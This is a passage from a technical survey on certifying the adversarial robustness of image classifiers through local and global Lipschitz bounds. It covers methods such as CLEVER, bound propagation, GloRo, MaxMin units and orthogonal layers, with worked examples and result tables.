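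Even the best ball can fail to improve on the global constant. The earlier example, $M(x)=\text{ReLU}(x+1)-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$, has slope 2 between $-1$ and $1$ and slope 1 elsewhere. At $x=3$ the margin is 4 and the boundary, at $x=0$, is 3 away. The global constant of 2 certifies a radius of $4/2=2$. A ball of radius 2 or less has a local constant of 1, but the certificate can't extend beyond the ball, so the certified radius is still at most 2. Any larger ball includes part of the steep region, so its local constant is 2 and the certified radius is again 2.

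Integrating the local constant outward, as Zhang and colleagues do, certifies the whole distance. The margin can fall by at most 1 per unit of distance until the perturbation has length 2, and by at most 2 per unit after that. The total fall over a distance $R \ge 2$ is therefore at most $2+2(R-2)$, which reaches 4 at $R=3$. This method requires the constant for several balls instead of one.

### Estimates from sampled gradients

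Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, estimate the local constant from gradients at random points in the ball. They divide the gradient lengths into batches and keep the largest from each. According to extreme value theory, if the batches are large, these maxima approximately follow a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end. They fit this distribution to the maxima and take its upper end as the local constant, so the estimate can exceed every gradient length in the sample. Their score, CLEVER, is the margin divided by this estimate.

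Goodfellow (2018) objected that CLEVER can overestimate robustness because of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients are tiny almost everywhere even though small perturbations can change its scores. Suppose a score is flat except on steep ramps that fill one millionth of the ball. Half a million random samples would have about a 61% chance of missing every ramp. All the sampled gradients would then be zero, and no statistical fit could recover the ramps' slope from them.

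The extreme value formula applies to very large batches, and nobody knows how large they must be for a given network. So CLEVER isn't a certificate, though it can still be useful for comparing networks.

### Exact constants and bounds on the Jacobian

*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) computes the local constant with a mixed-integer program. Each ReLU unit that can switch inside the region gets a 0-or-1 variable. Constraints require these variables to match an actual input in the region, which rules out impossible activation patterns, and a solver finds the remaining pattern with the steepest slope. The constraints include the biases. For $\text{ReLU}(x)-\text{ReLU}(-x)$, the method gives the correct constant of 1 instead of 2.

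The difficulty is again the number of activation patterns, since forty undecided units allow up to about a trillion. Jordan and Dimakis also prove strong inapproximability results, so even a rough estimate with a guarantee is intractable in the worst case. A smaller ball reduces the number of possible patterns because more units are certain to be on or off throughout it.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) compute upper bounds instead in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*. They first bound the input of every unit over the ball. A unit that is always on has slope 1, one that is always off has slope 0, and one that could be either has a slope between 0 and 1. They then propagate linear bounds backwards through the chain rule to bound the Jacobian. The largest Jacobian norm these bounds allow is a valid $K(r)$.

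If the result is too loose, their method picks an undecided unit and treats its two cases separately. For $\text{ReLU}(x)-\text{ReLU}(-x)$ in an interval around zero, both units are undecided, so the method can only bound the slope between 0 and 2. If the first unit is on, $x$ is positive and the second unit must be off, so the slope is 1. If the first unit is off, the slope is also 1. A single split therefore gives the exact constant. On very small networks, Shi and colleagues obtain bounds comparable to the exact values, and their method also runs on much larger networks, where exact computation is infeasible. But each split can double the number of cases, so on a large network they have to stop long before splitting every undecided unit.

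### Bounding the curvature instead

One can avoid the choice of a ball altogether by bounding how fast the slope changes. Let $g$ be the gradient's length at $x$, and suppose that the margin's second derivative along any straight line is never below $-\kappa$. Then

$$M(x+\delta)\;\ge\;M(x)-g\,\|\delta\|_2-\tfrac{\kappa}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2,$$

and setting the right-hand side to zero gives a certified radius of $\big(\sqrt{g^2+2\kappa M(x)}-g\big)/\kappa$. If $\kappa$ holds for the whole domain, one computes it once, and each new input needs only its margin and gradient.

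Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, get more out of the same curvature bound. They choose a number $\eta$ between 0 and $1/\kappa$ and minimise

$$\tfrac12\|\delta\|_2^2+\eta\,M(x+\delta)$$

over all perturbations $\delta$. At the nearest boundary point the margin is zero and the expression equals half the squared boundary distance, so its minimum can't be larger than that. The limit on $\eta$ makes the expression convex, and gradient descent can therefore find its true minimum. Trying different values of $\eta$ gives the best certificate.

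This method certifies the full distance on the stretched ellipse from the earlier examples, because the ellipse bends gently. On the ripples it certifies at most 0.06, less than the 0.20 from the Lipschitz constant, because steep, narrow ripples have very high curvature. The method also requires smooth units such as sigmoids. For a deep network, the curvature bound is built from layer norms, so it tends to become loose with depth, like the layer product bound.

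### Removing units that cannot change

The methods so far take a finished network and try to bound its slope. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use a much simpler bound in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, but they train the network to make that bound tight.

For each network input, the method computes an interval that contains every value a ReLU unit can receive inside the ball around that input. If the interval lies entirely below zero, the unit always outputs zero and can't transmit a change, so the method deletes the matching row from the weight matrix before the unit and the matching column from the matrix after it. The local bound is the product of the reduced matrices' norms. Deleting a row or column never increases a matrix's norm, so the local bound is never larger than the layer product bound.

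Huang and colleagues tried to tighten the bound further by multiplying together the matrices on either side of units that are always on, which could let the matrices' mismatched directions partly cancel. The resulting bound was a sum of four terms that can exceed the layer product, so they kept the simpler version.

An ordinary ReLU is constant only for negative inputs. Huang and colleagues cap its output at $\theta$, which the network learns separately for each unit, so that it is also constant for inputs above $\theta$. They illustrate the benefit with a three-layer network that has no biases. Its first two weight matrices are both $\text{diag}(3,2,1)$, the last is $(1\;\,1\;\,1)$, and every $\theta$ is 1. The layer product bound is $3\times3\times\sqrt3=9\sqrt3$, or about 15.6.

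For the input $(1,-1,0)$ and perturbations of length up to 0.1, the three values after the first matrix lie in $[2.7, 3.3]$, $[-2.2,-1.8]$ and $[-0.1,0.1]$. The first is always above the cap, so its output is 1, and the second is always negative, so its output is 0. Only the third can change, and the same is true after the second matrix. Each matrix is therefore reduced to a single entry of 1, and the local bound is $1\times1\times1=1$, which is exact.

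Most of this gain comes from using a local constant. The network's true global constant is $\sqrt{9^2+4^2+1^2}$, or about 9.9, so only a factor of about 1.6 comes from the looseness of the layer product. The gain depends heavily on the caps. With ordinary ReLUs, the second unit alone would drop out, and the bound would fall only from 15.6 to $9\sqrt2$, or about 12.7.

*Lipschitz-Certifiable Training with a Tight Outer Bound* (Lee, Lee and Park, 2020) makes more limited use of local information. Its method tracks two regions that each contain everything a perturbed input can produce at a given layer: a box of intervals, which depends on the input, and a ball whose radius is $\varepsilon$ times the product of the layer norms, which are global. Before the last layer, the method searches the overlap of the two regions for the worst case.

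Suppose that only two units $a$ and $b$ remain and that their changes reduce the margin by $2a+b$. If the ball has radius 1, the reduction is at most 2.24. If the box limits $a$ to 0.6 and $b$ to 1, it is at most 2.2. Because the point must lie in both regions, the reduction is at most 2.0, reached at $(0.6, 0.8)$. The overlap gives a tighter bound than either region alone, but the ball's radius still grows with the full norm of every layer. Huang and colleagues reduce those norms directly.

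### What training with a local bound achieves

Huang and colleagues add their bound to existing training methods, including those by Lee and colleagues and by Leino and colleagues. They also add a penalty to help keep units in a constant range throughout the ball. The table gives their results for a CIFAR-10 network with six convolutional and two fully connected layers, at radius 36/255, or about 0.14. MaxMin units take two values and output the larger, then the smaller. Huang and colleagues use a clipped version of these units.

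| Training | Units | Accuracy | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leino and colleagues, global bound | ReLU | 70.7% | 63.8% | 49.3% |
| The same with the local bound | Capped ReLU | 76.4% | 69.2% | 51.3% |
| Lee and colleagues | ReLU | 65.7% | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| The same with the local bound | Capped ReLU | 70.7% | 64.8% | 54.3% |
| Leino and colleagues, global bound | MaxMin | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% |
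| Lee and colleagues, with the local bound | Clipped MaxMin | 77.4% | 70.4% | 60.7% |

The local bound adds two to three percentage points of certified accuracy, and with ReLU units it adds at least five points of ordinary accuracy. These figures are the best of three runs. The capped ReLU network reaches 54.3% in its best run and averages 53.96%, with a standard deviation of 0.60, so its gain over 51.3% doesn't look like chance. But replacing ReLU with MaxMin while keeping the global bound adds nine points, so the choice of unit matters more here than whether the bound is global or local.

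The gains on other datasets are uneven. On handwritten digits at radius 1.58, the local bound raises certified accuracy from 50.1% to 55.8% with the method of Leino and colleagues, but only from 47.9% to 48.7% with that of Lee and colleagues. On Tiny-ImageNet, the gains range from zero to one percentage point.

Applying the local bound only after training achieves little. For the network trained with Lee and colleagues' method, certified accuracy rises from 51.3% to 51.8%. For an ordinarily trained network, the bound falls from 1.5 billion to 480 million, but it was already too large by a factor of millions. For an adversarially trained network, it falls from about 22,700 to 18,500. Neither of these two networks has any certified images.

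In the network trained with the local bound, the global bound is 7.89, only 18% above the average local bound of 6.68. It is also lower than the global bound of 11.35 in the network trained with Lee and colleagues' method. Training with a local bound thus lowered the global bound too, which fits the claim by Leino and colleagues that the right training can make a global bound nearly as good as a local one. The remaining gap still matters, because the global bound alone certifies 51.0% of the test images and the local bound 54.3%.

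Huang and colleagues also counted how many units could change inside the ball. Their network has more such units than the one trained with Lee and colleagues' method, yet its local bound is tighter. They conclude that training removes the rows and columns that contribute most to the norms and leaves the others free to help with classification.

### The cost of a bound for every image

The local bound needs new layer norms for every image, because each image fixes a different set of units. The power method used to compute these norms took an average of 137 steps to converge for the second-to-last layer of the CIFAR-10 network. Huang and colleagues save time by skipping the 51.0% of images that the global bound already certifies and the 35.2% that are misclassified or successfully attacked, which leaves 13.8% that need the local bound.

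This shortcut isn't available during training. Huang and colleagues' method took 69.8 seconds per pass over the CIFAR-10 training images, compared with 26.0 for Lee and colleagues' and 6.5 for Leino and colleagues'. Huang and colleagues store each image's singular vectors and start from them in the next pass, which keeps the number of power-method steps low. With two steps, certified accuracy was 54.3% when starting from stored vectors but 0.5% when starting from random ones, because the power method then badly underestimated the norms and the network learned to exploit the error. Even after it converges, the power method can slightly underestimate the true norm, so a strict proof would need Gram iteration instead.

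More accurate local bounds take even longer to compute. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* timed three versions of its algorithm on a laptop, using a random network with 30 layers of 100 units. For one ball, the most accurate version took 321 seconds, the intermediate one 54 seconds and the fastest 0.9 seconds. At 54 seconds per ball, computing a bound for one ball per image would take more than six days for 10,000 test images.

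### How the bound grows with the ball

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* starts from the semidefinite program LipSDP, which allows every ReLU unit any slope between 0 and 1, and narrows this range layer by layer. It bounds how fast a unit's input can change, then multiplies that bound by the radius of the ball to get an interval for the input. This interval determines the unit's smallest slope $\alpha$ and largest slope $\beta$. If the two are equal, the unit is linear inside the ball and adds no error.

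This works much better in tiny balls than in larger ones. For a random 30-layer network with leaky ReLU units, which have a small positive slope below zero, the Jacobian norm at the centre of the ball is 0.0015, and no valid bound can be lower. At radius 1/3125, the most accurate version gives this same value, so the bound is exact. The bound is 0.009 at radius 1/25 and about 85,000 at radius 1/5, so making the radius five times larger increases it by a factor of more than nine million. The true constant probably grows much more slowly. The bound grows so fast because, once some units in the early layers become undecided, the intervals for later units widen and make more units undecided, and this repeats through the 30 layers.

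A more realistic experiment in the same paper uses a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 128 ELU units, trained with a penalty on large derivatives. For each of 20 images, the paper computes local bounds in balls of radius 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256, and keeps the largest certified radius. These radii average 0.0122, which is 6.14 times the 0.0020 average from the layer product bound.

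Only a small part of this improvement comes from locality. On balls of radius 1/2, the local bound is 59.96 for all 20 images, which suggests that it contains no local information at that size. Replacing the layer product of 236.43 with 59.96 multiplies the certified radius by 3.9, and the smaller balls contribute the remaining factor of about 1.6.

One of the images shows the trade-off between the size of the ball and its Lipschitz constant. The image's margin is about 0.97, and its certified radius is this margin divided by $\sqrt2$ times the bound on the constant.

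| Radius of the ball | Bound in the ball | Margin divided by $\sqrt2\,\times$ bound | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 59.96 | 0.0115 | 0.0115 |
| 1/16 | 55.58 | 0.0124 | 0.0124 |
| 1/32 | 47.47 | 0.0145 | 0.0145 |
| 1/64 | 34.92 | 0.0197 | 0.0156 |
| 1/128 | 14.29 | 0.0481 | 0.0078 |
| 1/256 | 6.06 | 0.1134 | 0.0039 |

At radius 1/64 and below, the ball's edge limits the certificate. The best radius is between 1/64 and 1/32, and bisection would find it. Integrating the local bounds outward is better still and needs no further bounds. If we use 6.06 up to a distance of 1/256, 14.29 from there to 1/128, and so on, the possible fall doesn't reach the margin until 0.0227, which is 45% more than the best value in the table.

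All these radii are small. A standard attack with perturbations of length 0.5, about 40 times the average certified radius, fooled this network on only 4.25% of the test images. The looseness ratio is therefore probably still above 40 for most images.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* also has a mistake in its formula for ELU units. It gives the smallest slope below zero as a constant, although the true slope there falls towards zero. With the usual setting, the printed formula would make every ELU unit linear. The bounds would then be the same for all images and balls, but they aren't, so the experiments presumably used a different formula.

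### Replacing units with linear functions

Undecided units cause the cascade, so another approach is to remove some of them. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, take an adversarially trained network, replace some undecided ReLUs with linear functions with learned slopes and offsets, and continue training. A linear function has only one slope, so a verifier doesn't have to approximate it. Han and Kim choose units with wide input intervals and large outgoing weights, because those contribute most to the error in the next layer.

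Han and Kim test $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of up to 2/255 per pixel on CIFAR-10. For a small convolutional network, the local constant fell from 65.95 after adversarial training to 16.63 after grafting, and the share of images that a verifier could certify rose from 36.7% to 52.0%. Accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 80.1% to 71.1%. One of the weaker certified training methods in their comparison reached a constant of 20.82 and 49.5% verified accuracy. Two others reached 57.0% and 58.3% verified accuracy, with about the same accuracy on unperturbed images as the grafted network, although training took almost five times as long.

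The choice of units seems to matter little. When Han and Kim grafted the units with the lowest scores instead of the highest, the constant rose from 16.63 to 17.49 and verified accuracy fell from 52.0% to 51.7%, a difference of only three images out of the 1,000 they tested. Their full procedure also prunes 30% of the small weights and adds a penalty on undecided units, which may explain part of the improvement over adversarial training.

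Han and Kim's proof also has a gap. They state that replacing an undecided ReLU with a linear function of slope at most 1 never increases the local constant. But $\text{ReLU}(x)-\text{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, and replacing both units with linear functions of slope 1 gives $x-(-x)=2x$. The constant doubles because both units are now always on. Grafting can therefore increase a network's local constant, even though it makes the constant easier to bound.

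### Bounding the margin directly

One objection to using a local constant is that it shows only indirectly whether the margin stays positive inside the ball. Methods that bound every unit's range could continue to the last layer and bound the margin itself. In Huang and colleagues' three-layer example, the intervals that give a local constant of 1 also show that the output stays between 1 and 1.1. The constant only shows that it stays between 0.9 and 1.1, because it allows the output to fall below 1, which the intervals rule out.

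The exact minimum of the margin over the ball is never lower than $M(x)-rL(r)$, where $L(r)$ is the exact local Lipschitz constant, so computing that minimum directly always certifies at least as much. With approximate methods, either approach can certify more. Suppose that one layer rotates its two inputs by 45 degrees and the next rotates them back. After the first layer, interval bounds enclose the image of an $\ell_2$ ball of radius $r$ in a box of half-width $r$, and the box's corners give a range of $\pm\sqrt2\,r$ after the second. Each further pair of rotations widens the range again, while the Lipschitz constant of the whole chain remains 1. In Huang and colleagues' $\ell_2$ comparison on CIFAR-10, plain interval bounds reached a certified accuracy of only about 24%.

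Stronger verifiers avoid much of this error but take far more computation. One leading verifier, αβ-CROWN, propagates linear bounds and splits undecided units into cases. Huang and colleagues ran it on a CIFAR-10 network trained to have few undecided units, and it certified 51.1% of the images in about 150 GPU-hours. Their own method certified 53.5% in 7 minutes on a network with the same architecture but different training, so these results don't show which method is tighter. On an adversarially trained network, αβ-CROWN certified no images at the same radius. Verifiers have improved since these 2021 experiments.

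Direct verification seems better for a fixed network of moderate size, particularly with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, because an $\ell_\infty$ ball is a box. Han and Kim certify with αβ-CROWN and use the local constant only to explain why grafting helps. A Lipschitz bound is more useful during training, which requires a quick, differentiable bound for millions of images.

Both approaches reward ease of analysis, which is not the same as robustness. Han and Kim's largest network originally resisted attacks on 74.1% of test images, but αβ-CROWN could verify only 0.2%. After the network was grafted, pruned and retrained, αβ-CROWN could verify 51.4%, but accuracy under attack fell to 55.8%, which suggests that the network had become less robust.

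### Steep directions that do not lead to the boundary

Every ball around $x$ contains $x$, so a local constant can never be smaller than the gradient's length there. No certificate based on local constants, including the integrated one, can therefore exceed

$$\frac{M(x)}{\|\nabla M(x)\|_2}.$$

This value takes only one gradient to compute and shows in advance how much a better local bound could achieve, though, as on the ellipse, it isn't a safe radius. If the value is far below the length of the shortest perturbation an attack finds, either the attack is weak or, as with the ripples, the score is steep in a direction that doesn't lead to the boundary.

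For the digit image in the table, the bound in the smallest ball implies that this limit is at least 0.113, five times the radius certified by integrating outward. The main obstacle for this image is that the computed bound grows as the ball gets larger, so better bounding methods could still help. When the limit itself is low, only a different score or a certificate that distinguishes between directions can increase the certified radius.

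## Training networks so that a global constant suffices

For a trained network, a global constant can at best match a local one. During training, however, the score can still change, and scores with the same predictions can have very different slopes. Leino and colleagues prove that local constants have no advantage if one can choose the score freely. Whenever local constants certify a finite set of inputs for one score, there is another score for which a single global constant certifies the same inputs at the same radius.

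### One constant for a whole set of inputs

Let $f$ be a two-class score and $S$ a finite set of inputs, and suppose each input's local constant certifies it at radius $\varepsilon$. Take two inputs $y$ and $z$ in $S$ that $f$ assigns to different classes. If they were at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, their midpoint would lie within $\varepsilon$ of both, and their certificates would put it in both classes, which is impossible. Inputs in $S$ that $f$ assigns to different classes are therefore more than $2\varepsilon$ apart.

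Now assign every point of the input space to the nearest member of $S$. This divides the space into cells, called a Voronoi diagram. Neighbouring cells meet in flat faces, whose points are equally far from two members. Let $B$ consist of the faces between cells of different classes, and let $b$ be a point on the face between the cells of $y$ and $z$. Then

$$2\|y-b\|_2=\|y-b\|_2+\|b-z\|_2\ge\|y-z\|_2>2\varepsilon,$$

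so $b$ is more than $\varepsilon$ away from both. No other member of $S$ is closer to $b$, because $y$ and $z$ are its nearest ones. Every member of $S$ is therefore more than $\varepsilon$ from $B$.

Finally, let $g(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to $B$, with a plus sign in the cells of one class and a minus sign in those of the other. This is a signed distance function, so its global constant is 1. At each member $p$ of $S$, $g$ predicts the same class as $f$, and the certified radius is $|g(p)|/1>\varepsilon$. With more than two classes, the score of the nearest member's class is the distance to $B$ and all other scores are zero. (The published proof quotes a separation of only $\varepsilon$ at one point, but the step needs $2\varepsilon$, which the paper's own lemma provides.)

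Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, had already given a simpler construction, which requires only that examples with different labels are more than a distance $c$ apart. The score is $1$ or $-1$ at each example, depending on its label, changes linearly to zero at distance $c/2$, and is zero everywhere else. Its steepest slope is $2/c$, so every example has a certified radius of $1/(2/c)=c/2$. Unlike the score of Leino and colleagues, this one gives no prediction outside the balls around the examples, and the closest pair of examples with different labels limits the radius for all of them.

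Huster and colleagues also measured the distance from each image to the nearest image of another class. For 95% of the images, this distance is at least 4.06 on MNIST and 4.58 on CIFAR-10. Without the other 5%, a single constant can certify radii of half these distances, 2.03 and 2.29. The CIFAR-10 radius is 16 times the 36/255, or 0.14, at which researchers usually test CIFAR-10 networks.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) also starts from well-separated classes. As Leino and colleagues summarize it, the paper shows that a score that is smooth near the data is enough for robust classification. The Voronoi construction shows that data separated widely enough for a locally smooth score also allow a globally smooth one, so this result doesn't favour local constants as much as it seems to.

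### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers a finite set whose classes are already known, and it proves only that a suitable score exists. Certifying a test set this way would require building the test images and their classes into the score. On an image outside $S$, $g$ predicts the class of the nearest member of $S$, which is a poor way to classify photographs. Huster and colleagues likewise expect their function to generalize poorly.

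The theorem also uses the same radius for every input. Suppose that $S$ contains only the points 0 and 4.2 on a line and that $f$ changes class at 3.1, so the boundary distances are 3.1 and 1.1. The Voronoi face lies halfway between the points, at 2.1, so $g$ certifies a radius of 2.1 for both, and the radius at 0 is about a third smaller than it could be. Leino's 2023 existence result removes this limitation by using the distance to $f$'s own boundary.

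Neither result shows whether a network of practical size can represent such a score or whether training would find it. Huster and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units on MNIST and penalised its layer product bound. Strengthening the penalty enlarged the certified radii up to a point, after which it only reduced accuracy. Adding layers helped little. The certificates were about as weak on the training images as on new ones, so the networks failed even on a finite set for which a good score is guaranteed to exist. Huster and colleagues concluded that such networks underfit and that certification needed more expressive ones.

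### Training against the bound

Leino and colleagues call their own method GloRo, short for globally robust. It adds one artificial class, written $\bot$, which means "not certified". If class $j$ wins and $K_i$ is a computed bound on the global constant of score $i$, the score of the artificial class is

$$F_\bot(x)=\max_{i\ne j}\big(F_i(x)+(K_i+K_j)\,\varepsilon\big).$$

This is the highest score any rival could reach after a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$, plus the most the winner could lose. If the winner's score $F_j$ is higher, the prediction is certified at $\varepsilon$.

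In the earlier example, the scores were 7.1 for cat, 4.3 for dog and 1.0 for truck. If every $K_i$ is 10, the artificial class scores $4.3+2=6.3$ at $\varepsilon=0.1$, so the network predicts "cat". At $\varepsilon=0.2$, the artificial class scores 8.3, which is higher than the score for cat, so the network gives no certified prediction.

Training uses an ordinary classification loss in which $\bot$ is never the right answer. The loss falls when the margin grows or the bounds shrink, so gradient descent adjusts the weights to do both. Tsuzuku and colleagues instead raise the score of every rival class, which penalises the network even for rivals whose boundary is far away. In published results for CIFAR-10 at radius 0.14, their method certified 38.1% of the images and GloRo with ReLU units certified 49.3% to 51.0%, although the networks differed.

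The next table compares ordinary training with GloRo using MaxMin units.

| Dataset and radius | Training | Accuracy | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.58 | Ordinary | 99.0% | 45.4% | 0.0% |
| | GloRo | 97.0% | 81.9% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.14 | Ordinary | 85.7% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| | GloRo | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 0.14 | Ordinary | 35.9% | 19.4% | 0.0% |
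| | GloRo | 35.5% | 32.3% | 22.4% |

These results exceeded those of Lee and colleagues, who had trained with partly local bounds. Leino and colleagues also certified the entire CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds, compared with 5.8 seconds for Lee and colleagues' method.

### How tight the trained bounds are

The score in the Voronoi proof has the same steepness everywhere, so its global and local constants are equal. Leino and colleagues tested how close trained networks come to this equality by searching for pairs of inputs between which the difference of two scores changes as steeply as possible. Their search over the whole domain gives a lower bound on the global constant. They also searched balls of radius $\varepsilon$ around 100 random test images, and the average of those results is a lower bound on the mean local constant.

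| GloRo network | Computed global bound | Lower bound on global constant | Lower bound on mean local constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3 | 1.9 (83%) | 0.8 (35%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.8 | 11.0 (70%) | 3.7 (23%) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 12.5 | 5.9 (47%) | 0.8 (6%) |

For an ordinarily trained MNIST network, the three values were about 54,000, 140 and 17. The computed bound could therefore be nearly 400 times too large, compared with at most about 1.2 times for the GloRo network.

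The true percentages could all be higher, because a search can miss the steepest pair, especially in the large input spaces of CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Leino and colleagues also suggest that they used fewer steps of the power method when training on these two datasets, which could have made the bounds looser. But their listed settings use five steps for all three MaxMin networks, so the number of steps can't explain the differences in the table.

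On CIFAR-10, replacing the computed upper bound of 15.8 with the lower bound of 11.0 would raise certified accuracy from 58% to 64%. Because the true constant is at least 11.0, even calculating a single global constant for all pairs of classes exactly could not certify more than 64%. The 64% is not itself a valid certified accuracy, since the true constant may be larger than 11.0. Accuracy under attack is 69%, so at least five points of the gap between it and certified accuracy must come from something other than a loose bound on the constant. The attack may have missed some adversarial examples, or the score may change more slowly on the way to the boundary than at its steepest point.

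Huang and colleagues gained only two or three points from local constants on CIFAR-10 and at most one on Tiny-ImageNet, even though the local values suggest that the score is much flatter around typical images than the global bound guarantees.

A uniformly steep network does not necessarily certify well. With ReLU units, the MNIST network had a global bound of 3.2 and lower bounds of 3.0 and 2.1, which are 94% and 66% of the global bound. These percentages are closer to the ideal than the MaxMin network's, but the share of images the ReLU network certified was at least ten percentage points lower. A linear classifier would reach 100% on both percentages.

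### Why ReLU wastes the constant

MaxMin helps because ReLU networks can't always represent a function with a layer product bound as small as the function's Lipschitz constant. Huster and colleagues show this with $|x|$, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. A ReLU network can compute it as $\text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(-x)$, but the layer product bound is then 2, and no ReLU network that computes $|x|$ has a smaller bound when the layers' constants are measured in the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

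Their proof considers the score along a straight line through the input space and adds the sizes of all slope changes to the absolute slopes at the two far ends. For a ReLU network with layer product bound $k$, this total is at most $2k$. For $|x|$, the slope changes by 2 and has size 1 at each end, so the total is 4 and $k$ must be at least 2. A zigzag with slopes of $1$ and $-1$ and ten turns also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its total is 22, so $k$ must be at least 11.

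Huster and colleagues extend this limit to the $\ell_2$ norm with the inequality $\|W\|_2\le\|W\|_\infty$. The inequality is false for some matrices, such as a column of two 1s, for which $\|W\|_2\approx1.41$ and $\|W\|_\infty=1$. ReLU networks nevertheless have a similar problem in $\ell_2$. Suppose that every layer has a constant of 1. The gradient of the score is a product of the layers' Jacobians, none of which can lengthen it, so it has length 1 only if no layer shortens it. A ReLU shortens the gradient whenever it blocks a unit that carries part of it. So if the gradient has length 1 at almost every input, all the units that carry it must always be active, which makes the network linear.

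MaxMin avoids this because it only reorders its inputs. Its Jacobian swaps two coordinates or leaves them alone, so it preserves the length of every gradient. Leino credits Anil, Lucas and Grosse with showing that this property, called gradient-norm preservation, is crucial for tight bounds that are quick to compute. To produce $|x|$, a network can map $x$ to the pair $(x,-x)/\sqrt2$, sort it into $(|x|,-|x|)/\sqrt2$, then subtract the second value from the first and divide by $\sqrt2$. Both weight matrices have norm 1, so the layer product bound is exactly 1.

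### Orthogonal layers

The linear layers must also preserve length. A square matrix does this if it is orthogonal ($W^\top W=I$). All its singular values are then 1, so a network of square orthogonal layers and MaxMin units needs no separate calculation of its Lipschitz constant.

The difficulty is that an ordinary training step destroys orthogonality. One solution is to compute each orthogonal matrix from unrestricted parameters. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use

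$$W=I-2P,\qquad P=V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top,$$

where $V$ has fewer columns than rows and training can change it freely. $P$ projects onto the space that $V$'s columns span, so $P^2=P$ and $W$ is a reflection. It is symmetric, and $W^2=I-4P+4P=I$, so it is orthogonal for every $V$ with linearly independent columns.

Making a convolution's small matrix of filter weights orthogonal isn't enough to make the convolution itself orthogonal, because the filter acts on overlapping patches. Lai and colleagues use a Fourier transform to split a convolution that wraps around the image's edges into a separate matrix for each frequency, then apply the formula to each matrix. Some older methods approximate an orthogonal layer by iteration. If the iteration stops too early, the layer's constant can exceed 1 and the certificate may be invalid.

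Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, update the orthogonal matrices directly. Each training step multiplies a matrix by a small rotation, which keeps it orthogonal. To save time, they approximate the rotation with the first few terms of a series, and once per pass through the data they replace the matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one.

LipNeXt also uses no convolutions. The LipNeXt paper proves that a single-channel convolution that wraps around the edges preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to $1$ or $-1$. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Its activation takes the absolute value of some coordinates. If it does this to half of them, it is equivalent to MaxMin after a rotation.

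### Networks trained towards signed distance

Gradients can shrink even in a network with orthogonal layers, because a layer with more outputs than inputs must shorten some gradients as they pass back through it. The global constant is still at most 1, but in most places the score may change much more slowly than that bound allows.

Brau and colleagues built a network in 2023 that avoids all such layers. It rearranges each block of four neighbouring pixels into four channels, which adds channels without adding values. In the last layer, the weight rows of any two classes differ by a vector of length 1. The difference between any two scores therefore has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, so the margin itself is a certified radius.

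They compared this unitary-gradient network with three other 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10. For each correctly classified image, they divided the certified radius by the length of the shortest perturbation that an attack found. An attack may miss a shorter perturbation, so this ratio is a lower bound on the true one.

| Network | Certified share of the attack distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
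| ResNet9 | 26% | 78.7% |
| LargeConvNet | 44% | 79.0% |
| LipConvNet5 | 52% | 78.0% |
| Unitary-gradient network | 96% | 72.6% |

A share of 96% corresponds to a looseness ratio of about 1.04, so corners like that of $\max(x_1,x_2)$ seem to add little looseness for this network near the test images. In a separate comparison, the attack had to keep pixel values within their valid range and so needed longer perturbations. The best share then fell to 71%, compared with 34% to 58% for the other networks.

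The tighter certificate came with a loss of about six points of accuracy. Even an exact certificate has little use if the decision boundary is close to the input, so the share alone doesn't show which network is more robust.

Brau and colleagues raised the accuracy to as much as 78.5% by enlarging the images from 32 to 256 pixels per side, and their network then had higher certified accuracy than the others at every radius tested. But they measured the radii on the enlarged images. Copying each pixel into an 8-by-8 block makes any perturbation of the original eight times as long, so a radius of 0.5 on the enlarged image would protect the original only up to about 0.06. The comparison between the networks is fair if the attacker alters the enlarged image, but these radii cannot be compared with the usual CIFAR-10 results.

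### Flat pieces around a corner

MaxMin networks are piecewise linear, like ReLU networks, so their level sets can't match the arc of points at distance $\varepsilon$ from a corner either.

A local constant might seem to offer a way out, since it can vary from point to point. Leino proves that it doesn't, even if one knows it exactly. If the local constant in balls of radius $\varepsilon$ is the same all along the arc, an exact certificate would require the same margin along the whole arc, which is again impossible. Otherwise, it must jump somewhere, because a piecewise linear score has only finitely many slopes. Take two points on the arc on either side of a jump, with constants $K$ and $K+\delta$. Certificates are never too large, so the margin at the first point is at most $\varepsilon K$. If the points are close enough together, the margin at the second is less than $\varepsilon K+\varepsilon\delta$.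 Its certified radius is then less than

$$\frac{\varepsilon K+\varepsilon\delta}{K+\delta}=\varepsilon,$$

although its boundary distance is exactly $\varepsilon$.

A shorter argument also covers constants integrated outward. An exact certificate needs a gradient that points along the shortest path to the boundary. The shortest paths from points on the arc all end at the corner and run in infinitely many directions, but a piecewise linear score has only finitely many gradients.

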